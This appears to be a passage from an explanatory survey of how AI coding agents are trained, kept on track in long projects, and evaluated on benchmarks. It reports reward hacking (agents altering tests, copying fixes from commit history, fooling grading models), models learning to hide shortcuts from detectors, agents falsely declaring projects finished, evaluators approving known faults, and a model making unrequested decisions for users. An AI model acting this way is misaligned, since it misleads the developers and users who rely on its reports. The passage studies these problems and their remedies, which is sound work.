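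Training on long tasks can also teach a model unwanted habits. Kimi (2026), the launch announcement for Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. A likely reason is that an agent in a training sandbox is rewarded for finishing the task and has nobody to ask when something is unclear.

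### What the open experiments measured

Early open projects differed in what they rewarded and where they got their tasks. SWE-RL (2025) rewarded patches for textual similarity to the human fix, without running tests. Chen and colleagues had already shown this kind of measure to be unreliable. SWE-Gym (2025) packaged real issues with environments for running the code, and SWE-smith added more tasks by planting bugs.

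The RepoFactory experiments compared several such collections. A strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted the tasks in each collection, and the team kept about 11,000 of its better rollouts from each. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on each set separately and tested the resulting models in Claude Code. All the training was supervised, so the results show how useful the tasks and recorded rollouts are for supervised training, but not how useful the tasks would be for reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in percent. In NL2Repo, the agent must build a whole project from a description, and Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks.

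| Training data | NL2Repo | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8 | 65.8 | 42.4 | 59.7 | 33.7 |
| SWE-smith | 22.6 | 59.4 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 31.5 |
| SWE-rebench | 23.1 | 68.8 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenSWE | 25.2 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 57.0 | 37.1 |
| RepoFactory | 46.4 | 72.2 | 47.6 | 61.0 | 40.5 |

Training on SWE-smith lowered the score on all five benchmarks. Of the six older collections in the experiment, only SWE-rebench improved the result on SWE-bench Verified. The starting model was probably better at this sort of bug fixing than the models the older collections were built for, and further training on familiar tasks may have weakened skills it already had. If so, SWE-smith could still be a reasonable choice for the weaker models of 2025. RepoFactory's developers also ran the comparison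 themselves, and they had more reason to tune their own pipeline than the alternatives.

RepoFactory's largest gain, 22.6 points, is on NL2Repo, which closely resembles its training tasks. It gained between 1.3 and 6.8 points on the other four benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max, the teacher model that produced the rollouts, scores 55.9% on NL2Repo, so the smaller model closed about 70% of the gap between their scores.

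Before training, the pipeline also tries to make each environment more useful. It scores each one as Q = A × C × S, where A is 1 if the environment passes the validity check and 0 otherwise. C measures how much the functions depend on one another, as the share of function pairs in which one can reach the other through a chain of calls. S grows with the amount of code and the number of outside libraries it uses. An agent revises the project, its description and its tests for up to 12 rounds to raise Q. The trained model scored 46.4% on NL2Repo with these revisions and 41.3% without them.

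Part of that difference may come from the environments that the revisions recovered. A smaller experiment controlled for this by fixing the number of rollouts at 2,000. The NL2Repo score rose from 30.2% to 32.9% when S was increased over successive rounds, and to 32.5% when C was increased instead. The number of environments had a much larger effect. The score was 36.5% with 3,000 environments and 46.4% with 5,577, and was still rising at the end.

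### When tests reward the wrong behaviour

If the tests for the username bug tried a line break only on the first validator, a rollout that fixed only that validator would earn full reward, and the update would encourage incomplete fixes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes gaps like this from shortcuts, where the final patch passes but the agent reached it illegitimately. The agent might download the original pull request, find the fix in leftover repository history, alter the tests, or write code that fits only the tests it can see. Both gaps and shortcuts let an agent satisfy the verifier without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Agents also cheat in evaluations, but during training each successful cheat makes further cheating more likely.

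GRPO can quickly reinforce a shortcut. If one of eight rollouts succeeds by using it while the other seven attempt the task legitimately and fail, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Once all eight rollouts use the shortcut, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task.

This also happens when a language model does the grading. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent being trained on general tool use learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the grading model to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this in later experiments.

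Developers can make the verifier harder to fool. Hidden tests prevent an agent from fitting its code to known cases, although they still miss whatever the test writers did not think of. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long projects, generates some test inputs only at grading time and measures speed on different inputs from those used to check correctness, so that a program cannot pass by storing the answers. A step earns nothing if fewer tests run than expected. Its developers also tested the verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tests repaired verifiers against stronger agents than those used to find the flaws, because an agent may become able to fool its verifier as training proceeds.

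Another approach is to review how the agent reached its result. *The Verification Horizon* uses a second language model to monitor rollouts during training. *hacktrace* (2026) proposes a detector that needs less compute, checks for shortcuts while the agent is still writing code, and can subtract a penalty from the reward. But the penalty applies only when the detector finds a shortcut, so the model may learn to hide its shortcuts.

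For this reason, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, leave the reward for an exploit unchanged and repair the environment during training. Hiding the exploit earns the model no extra reward, and the exploit soon stops working. Across 20 experiments with GRPO, this reduced cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. On tasks kept out of training, pass@8 rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The method did better than penalties, discarding suspicious rollouts, or repairing environments only before training, which cannot cover loopholes that the model discovers only once it has become more capable.

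These are the clearest published figures for any of the remedies, and they suggest that reward hacking wastes training as well as corrupting it. However, they come from the method's developers at Tencent, and the repairs depend on someone or something noticing the exploit. An undetected shortcut still earns full reward and is not counted in the 0.06%.

### Where the gains come from

Measuring how much pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute (the computation a model uses while working) and the harness each contributed to the progress would require changing one of them at a time, which developers of large models rarely do in public. GLM-5 scored 50 on an index of general ability from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, up from 42 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. But its developers had also doubled the number of parameters since GLM-4.5, changed the architecture, and expanded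 the training data and the reinforcement learning. Before its final training stages, the model was trained on about 10 million issues paired with pull requests, or some 160 billion tokens. Some of the skill that appears to come from reinforcement learning may have come from this earlier training.

The effect of supervised training can be measured most cleanly, because the starting model and harness can stay the same. RepoFactory's gain of 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 32 more solved tasks. A stronger model wrote the training rollouts, so the gain partly reflects skill which that model had acquired through its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. In experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues, the Nebius model scored 24.5 points higher than its starting model in OpenHands.

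The 25-point improvement in pass@8 that Lu and colleagues report shows how much reinforcement learning depends on sound environments, but not how much a model gains from reinforcement learning overall. That overall gain is harder to isolate in recent open models because they merge several separately trained versions. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialist models, each with its own supervised and reinforcement learning, which the developers combined into one. According to codepointer, Kimi K3 combines nine.

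More inference compute can improve results without any change to the model, as Codex's pass@100 score on HumanEval showed. But training now also determines how well a model uses extra compute. During reinforcement learning, Kimi K3 had a token budget for each problem and received a reward of −1 for exceeding it. Gradually lowering the budget produced versions that reason less. A model's score at maximum effort therefore depends on both its training and the compute used during the test.

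The harness seems to account for little of Kimi K3's coding score. According to Kimi's figures, the model scored 67.5% on the DeepSWE benchmark in Moonshot's own harness and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. Moonshot varied the harness during training, which may explain why the model depends less on its harness than the smaller models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested. However, two scores on one benchmark are weak evidence.

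Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish too little about their leading models for outsiders to tell how much of the rise in SWE-bench scores since 2023 came from reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need scores for the same model before and after each stage of training, in the same harness and with the same token budget, as well as the number and type of training environments used.

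## How agents are kept on course through long projects

The username fix fits easily into one context window, but a project that takes days does not. A model's weights stay the same while it works, so anything a later session needs to know has to be in text that the agent or the harness saved. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a team working in shifts where nobody remembers the earlier shifts.

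Larger context windows help only up to a point, because a model becomes worse at finding and using details as its window fills, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two likely reasons. The model relates every token to every other, so 10,000 tokens involve about 100 million pairs and 100,000 tokens about 10 billion. It also learned mostly from shorter texts. The decline is gradual, but users notice it. slhck.info (2026), a developer's blog, reports that Claude Code and Codex now work alone for much longer than they did a year earlier, but still fail when given a whole project in one session.

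### Summaries, notes and handovers

Compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary, is usually the first remedy. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out repeated messages and old tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

A summary may leave out details that matter later. For the username bug, it might record that the agent changed `$` to `\Z` in both validators but omit that the agent had also checked `^` and found nothing wrong. The agent might then repeat the check, or change `^` for no reason. Anthropic advises developers to test their summary prompts on long, complex runs, and to make sure the summaries capture everything relevant before trying to shorten them. A milder form of compaction deletes only old tool results, which the agent can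 often get back by running the command again.

Training can make compaction work better. Vaughan (2026) describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first Codex model trained to work across several context windows. Earlier models received summaries from the harness but had not been trained to use them, and they tended to lose track of the task. OpenAI also credits compaction for GPT-5.2-Codex's better performance on long tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025).

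But compaction was not enough when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session found half-written, undocumented code and spent much of its time working out what had happened. Later in the project, a new session would see how much already worked and declare the job finished.

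Anthropic solved this by having the first session set up the project for later ones. That session wrote a setup script and a progress log, and made a first commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, the version-control program. It also expanded the request into a list of over 200 features, each with testing steps and marked as failing. Each later session read the log and the Git history, made some progress, and left the code tidy enough for someone else to continue. The list makes an agent less likely to call the project finished too early, because it shows what is still missing. But if an agent marks a feature as passing without trying it, later sessions have little reason to look at it again.

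Version history preserves the exact text of every committed change, so an agent can compare versions or undo a mistake. It doesn't preserve attempts the agent abandoned before committing, or reasons left out of commit messages. Notes can record both. In the project described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, agents stuck on a bug often kept a file of failed approaches. But notes go out of date, and a file that only grows becomes another long text to search. Lin therefore told his agents at Cursor, a code editor company, to rewrite their scratch file frequently instead of adding to it, as he describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

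OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run built around such files. An OpenAI employee gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty repository and a detailed specification for a design tool, and let it work for about 25 hours without interruption. Four files held the state of the project:

- `Prompt.md` contained the specification, including what not to build, the fixed constraints and the checks that defined "done".
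- `Plan.md` divided the work into milestones, each with its own validation commands. If a check failed, the agent had to repair the fault before moving on. The file also recorded decisions, so that the agent would not keep reversing them.
- `Implement.md` told the agent how to work: follow the plan, keep changes small, and test after each milestone.
- `Documentation.md` listed progress, known problems and the reasons for decisions, so that a person could return after several hours and see what had happened.

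Codex used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The resulting tool lets users draw layouts, attach comments, go back to earlier versions and export a design as code. OpenAI calls it "not perfect or production-ready". The post doesn't compare the run with one that lacked the files, so it is unclear how much the files contributed.

A harness can also discard the history and start a fresh session with a handover note, which is called a context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed resets because it began to wrap up work before it was finished as its context window filled, a tendency sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic found that compaction alone did not stop this. Resets did, but each new session had only the information in the note and the saved files, and every restart used extra tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the tendency, so Anthropic dropped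 the resets and went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this episode to argue that developers should keep rechecking the assumptions about model limitations built into their harnesses.

### Subagents and separate checkers

An agent can save context by delegating part of its work to a subagent, a separate session with an empty context window and a narrow task. The subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens as it searches a codebase, but it often returns a report of only 1,000 to 2,000, according to Anthropic. The main agent receives only that report, which may not show that anything is missing. A subagent sent to find where Django checks usernames might report the first validator but miss the second, and the main agent would then fix only one.

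Separate agents are also useful for checking work. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own output even when a person can see it is mediocre. A second agent also tends to be generous, but developers can make it strict more easily than they can make an agent critical of its own work.

In one experiment, Anthropic had a single agent and a team of three agents each build a program for making simple 2D games. The team's planner expanded the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features. A generator wrote the code in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished, and one agreement listed 27 criteria. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. The team's games worked, although one level had a wall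 too high to jump over. The team's run cost over 20 times as much. The two runs differed in the planner, the evaluator and the amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator was also poor at first. It found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, or it tested only the obvious features. The engineer in charge searched its logs for bad verdicts and rewrote its instructions several times. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

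With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages and had the evaluator check only the finished build. When asked for a music-production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours of a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Because the evaluator could not hear the music, it was less useful for judging how it sounded. Anthropic now considers an evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator already does well alone.

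### Many agents on one codebase

A single session does one thing at a time, so a large project is slow even when nothing goes wrong. Running several agents in parallel creates the same coordination problems that human teams have. Two agents may choose the same task or edit the same lines, and if Git cannot combine their changes, someone has to resolve the merge conflict.

Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how these problems arose when Cursor tried to build a web browser with agents. He first gave all the agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from writing to the file at once, but agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and did about as much work as two or three. Lin then replaced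 the lock with a rule that an update would fail if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but with no agent in charge, the agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

Lin next divided the work into roles. A planner set out the whole approach, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This worked better, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and a plan made at the start was poorly suited to problems that came up later. He then let the executor do the planning too, so one agent had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, refuse to create more than a few tasks, and announce completion too early.

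He settled on a tree of agents. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It creates tasks, and when an area is large enough to divide, it creates a subplanner, which can create further subplanners. Each worker takes a single task, works on its own copy of the repository, and has no information about the wider project. When it finishes, it sends the planner one note about what it did, what it found and where it departed from the task. The planner can then revise its plan without reading everything the worker read, although, as with a subagent, it gets only the information in the note.

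Lin says in an interview with Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the project's peak. Most commits caused no merge conflicts, because the planners gave out tasks that rarely overlapped. Lin had first used an integrator, an agent that checked and merged the other agents' work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so he removed it and let them resolve conflicts themselves.

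Lin also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and overwrite one another's repairs. Lin reports that without the rule, errors appeared at a low, steady rate and other agents soon fixed them. He suggests a final pass to clean up a copy of the code before release.

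Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a much simpler system to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. His 16 agents had no planner and no direct way to communicate. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted the file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could handle them. The task files probably worked better than Cursor's lock because each task had its own, so claiming one did not hold up the other agents. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of failing tests, which gave them a ready-made list of separate tasks.

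The system broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle, an independent source of correct answers. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to see whether the fault disappeared. Each agent tested different files and so found different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

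Ordinary programming tools can also slow down a large group of agents. In Cursor's runs, hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the disk. A later run that split the browser into many separate packages spent far less time compiling and got several times as much done. At Anthropic, merges per day grew more than tenfold, and the company built its own version-control system after the old one became the biggest bottleneck in development.

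### Four projects and their defects

The compiler and the browser are two of four projects often cited as evidence that agents can do large pieces of work. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* presents the third, vinext, as a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. One engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built it with an AI model. In the fourth, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

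| Project | Specification | Tests or oracle | Human role | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | A short outline; compatibility with GCC | Compiler test suites and GCC | Carlini built the harness and tests | Two weeks; just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | Published web standards | Reference screenshots; checks by the Rust compiler | Lin built the harness and revised the instructions between runs | About a week for the longest run; trillions of tokens |
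| vinext | The behaviour of Next.js | Over 1,700 unit tests and 380 end-to-end tests | One engineer planned and directed the work | One week; about $1,100 |
| Bun port | 535,496 lines of Zig | The original program | One engineer supervised | 11 days |

Carlini specified a few features of the compiler's design and left the details to the agents, which had no internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. The model generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line of the compiler, so most of its output was not part of the final code.

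Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks and put most of his own effort into the tests and their feedback. He kept the test output short to save context, and put each error and its cause on one line so that agents could search for it. He also added a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on full test runs. When he saw agents making a new kind of mistake, he wrote tests to catch it.

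The compiler still has serious gaps. Starting Linux on a standard PC requires some 16-bit code that has to fit within 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC handles this step instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all optimizations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimizations off.

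Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Carlini set up continuous integration, which automatically tests each change, and enforced it more strictly so that agents could not commit code that broke what already worked. He tried hard to fix several of the remaining defects but did not fully succeed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks design and stewardship become more important as agents take over writing code.

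Cursor's browser, FastRender, ran to over a million lines of code and had a rougher reception. The personal blog emsh.cat reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that recent changes had been added despite failing checks. Willison (2026) also mentions the failing checks, along with the lack of build instructions, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's post of the same name. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison used them to build a working browser. It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated beside one of them. The tolerance for errors that kept the agents productive may explain why the first version did not compile. A final clean-up pass of the kind Lin later suggested would probably have caught the errors.

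Critics also disputed Cursor's claim that the agents had built the browser from scratch. The agents had used outside libraries such as Taffy, which handles part of the page layout. One agent had added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because other agents had not yet finished the browser's own engine. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which components the agents should write themselves. Software Improvement Group, a software-quality firm, quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents' planning documents used the existing browser projects Servo and Chromium as guides.

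Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, called the result "a uniquely bad design" in a comment quoted on Hacker News, though he thought the agents had done more than wire existing parts together. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that it worked at all and that agents could manage a codebase of that size, even poorly. He added in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, do much more with about a million lines each.

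Lin traces many of the faults to his own instructions. When he told agents to implement the web standards, they spent time on features that few websites use. He had assumed that they would make the browser reasonably fast, but they balanced speed against other goals only after he explicitly asked them to and enforced time limits. An early version also had a basic structure that could not grow into a full browser. He could not redirect the agents during a run, because the system accepts no new instructions once it has started.

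Cloudflare's vinext was a smaller job. According to *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, an engineer spent a couple of hours working out a plan with Claude, and AI then wrote almost every line of code. In Cloudflare's early benchmarks, vinext built websites up to four times as fast as Next.js and reduced the code sent to the browser by up to 57%. These are best cases from a company that wants developers to run their sites on its servers. Cloudflare also reports that some customers were already using vinext in production. But as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out, the announcement describes vinext as experimental, so customers use it at their own risk.

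The Bun port involved far more code than the compiler but left the agents less to decide, because the original Zig code showed what the program should do and how its parts could fit together. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can translate a large program in days, but weak evidence that they could have designed it.

### The advantage of copying existing software

All four projects therefore benefited greatly from existing software. Years of work had gone into deciding how C compilers, browsers and Next.js should behave, and the agents could use the results. The models had probably also seen the source code of several compilers and browsers in pretraining, so cutting off the internet did not make them work entirely from scratch. Agents get similar help in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, where they have to reproduce existing programs and the originals supply the right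 answers. A company that wants new software usually has no finished version for comparison.

Specifications and tests cannot explain the whole achievement, though, because earlier models had them too. Carlini used the compiler project as a benchmark for the whole Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Improvements to the harness may account for some of this progress.

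The web standards were also available when Lin first asked Opus 4.5 to build a browser and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of its work and repeatedly claimed success when it was far from finished. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and that existing test suites would make it possible. He was surprised when one of roughly the quality he had in mind appeared three years early. Sustaining coherent work over weeks and hundreds of thousands of lines of code was new, even if the intended result was already specified.

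OpenAI's design tool and Anthropic's music program are closer to original work, since neither had to match a particular existing product. But they provide weaker evidence, because both belong to familiar types of software, the longer run lasted about a day, and the companies that sell the models judged the results.

### From demonstration to use

Most of these projects were meant to show what agents could build, rather than to produce software people would rely on. Carlini writes that the compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. He published the source code and planned to let Claude keep working on its defects. As a former penetration tester, paid to break into companies' products, he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. He warns that passing tests rarely means the job is done.

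Lin never intended the browser for production, and Fortune (2026) also reported that it was not ready for general use. Development continued after the criticism. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, said he had fixed the build errors and begun to replace many of the borrowed components with code written for the project. In a later run, he listed the libraries that agents could not use and had them break the browser into packages. These changes badly broke the code, but within a few days the agents had it converging on a working state again.

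Cursor's work on its own products came closer to ordinary use. A long-running agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster, and Lin reports that Cursor merged the code and planned to release it soon. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's code editor from one user-interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines of code and removing 193,000. The new version passed the automatic checks but still needed careful review when Lin described it.

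## What coding benchmarks and time horizons measure

Nobody can test every new model by having it build a compiler or browser, so people who compare agents rely mostly on benchmark scores and time horizons, which convert benchmark results into a length of human working time. Both depend heavily on choices the evaluators make before the agent starts.

### One agent, several scores

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes 100 tasks from enhancement proposals, the documents in which open-source projects such as Python and Kubernetes discuss a large change before anyone writes the code. The average proposal has about 5,000 words, and the human solution changes about 5,500 lines in a codebase of 2.4 million. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code resolved 14% of the tasks, and none of the other 27 pairings of model and harness did better.

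A task is "resolved" when the agent's code passes every test. The same code completed 26.3% of the proposals' testable sections and passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests. The resolved rate is low partly because one missed requirement in a long proposal fails the whole task.

The instructions mattered even more. Peng and colleagues repeated the test after adding a file tree and a list of the required functions and classes, both taken from the human solution. With these additions, Opus 5 resolved 34% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex rose from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode rose from 1% to 17%. Opus 5 had solved almost five times as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol with the proposal alone, but only 1.4 times as many with the fuller instructions. A benchmark with detailed specifications therefore misses much of the difference between these two agents, which is how well they work out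 where a change belongs.

Every agent had one attempt at each task and six hours to finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode produced nothing to analyse in 49 of its 100 attempts, mostly because time ran out before it submitted anything, so a longer limit might well have raised its score of 5%. Opus 5 resolved 14% of tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but the average cost per task was $15.30 in Claude Code and $43.60 in mini-SWE-agent. A cap of $20 per task would have stopped many of the mini-SWE-agent runs and probably led to different scores for the two harnesses.

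Scores also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. Peng and colleagues accepted only changes of at least 1,000 lines across at least ten files, and Opus 5 scores 14% on their tasks. It scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, where the average fix is 38 lines, so neither number is its success rate at programming in general.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

In the six months to February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of these tasks, the reviewers found flaws that made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

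Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. One task concerned Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before any check runs. A further 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the agent received the report of only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

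The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though it is often misread as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. Auditing tasks that a model tends to fail is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that are too lenient.

The second fault was contamination, meaning that the tasks and their answers were in the models' training data. The repositories and the benchmark are all public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out details the models could not have worked out. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes. For the Django username bug, Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than the task's number and wrote out the gist of the report and the complete fix,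 with both changed patterns in the right places.

OpenAI had first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

The two faults are worse together, because a test that requires an unstated name lowers the scores of agents that have to guess it, but not of a model that remembers the original fix. Near the top of the scale, scores therefore begin to depend partly on memory. Opus 5 later solved 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have inferred some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it probably also remembered some answers.

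The news site The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its withdrawal, because a contaminated benchmark can inflate competitors' scores, especially those of open models. That may be so, but OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model and published examples that anyone can compare with the original fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro and the same problem again

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI built it on the same design, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The average solution is about 300 lines long. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

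OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Agents based on Codex investigated these in the actual repositories, running tests and checking whether nearby code resolved apparent ambiguities. After a researcher reviewed the agents' findings, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) counted as broken. Five engineers also judged each flagged task separately and found 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

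Given these figures, the best agent, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a few dozen tasks that OpenAI considers unfair, either by guessing what the tests required or by finding out. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the investigating agents in 4.1%. The other broken tasks, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark, have tests that are too strict or instructions that are vague or misleading. An agent that failed all of these and solved every other task would score about 75% to 77%.

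The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after discovering that models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Memorization seems to have mattered less on Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's contamination test found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

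The faults in both benchmarks come from the pull requests they were built from. People working on a pull request can ask each other what they meant, and its tests check one particular change. The contributor who fixed the username bug, for example, learned from a reviewer which case to look at next. An agent working on a benchmark task gets only the opening message of such a conversation, but its code has to pass tests written at the end.

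### Newer benchmarks

Several newer benchmarks use tasks written specifically for them instead of old pull requests. The 2026 results below show that a percentage means little unless the reader knows how it is defined.

| Benchmark | Task | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Code Bench | Build a web application from a short specification | Average share of user-interface tests passed | 92.4% (highest) |
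| DeepSWE | 113 original engineering tasks; average solution 1,670 lines | Tasks solved | 67.5% (Kimi K3, developer's figure) |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 change requests by practising engineers | Partial credit | 67.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| FrontierSWE | Coding tasks under one shared setup | Average normalized task score | 65.5 (highest) |
| LoLBench | Implement a proposal in a very large codebase | Tasks in which every test passes | 14% (Claude Opus 5) |

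The figures for Vibe Code Bench and FrontierSWE come from *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), which studies whether companies will start to build software they now buy. The paper notes that the 92.4% is an average over tests, not the share of applications that work. A test counts as passed when at least 90% of its steps succeed, so an application can earn most of the credit while one of its main functions is broken. The agents also start in a prepared environment, so they skip some of the setup a customer would have to do.

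### Four errors and their direction

The audits show four different ways in which a score can go wrong.

| Error | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Raises it | Gemini 3 Flash knew the username fix |
| Tests that reject good work | Lowers it | The Pylint tests require the name `get_annotation` |
| Tests that accept bad work | Raises it | A test tries a line break on only one of Django's two validators |
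| Reward hacking during the evaluation | Raises it if the evaluator misses it | The agent copies the fix from the commit history |

If an evaluator counts detected reward hacking as a failure, the score may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available.

The errors differ in size between models, so they do not cancel out. Strict tests penalize every agent that lacks inside knowledge. Leaks favour the model that saw more of the material in training, often the newer one, so a rising score can partly reflect growing contamination. A stronger agent may also be better at finding shortcuts.

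Loosening a test that is too strict may let bad patches through. Peng and colleagues tried to limit both problems. Their fail-to-pass tests check only behaviour that is visible from outside the program, so the agent may organize and name its internal code as it likes. The researchers then made wrong versions of the human solutions by leaving out a feature or changing a required value. They generated more tests for the versions that the existing tests missed, and kept a test only if it rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

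### From success rates to hours

A score of 65% on one benchmark and 14% on another cannot show how fast agents are improving, and scores on every benchmark eventually approach the maximum. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, therefore expresses results in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

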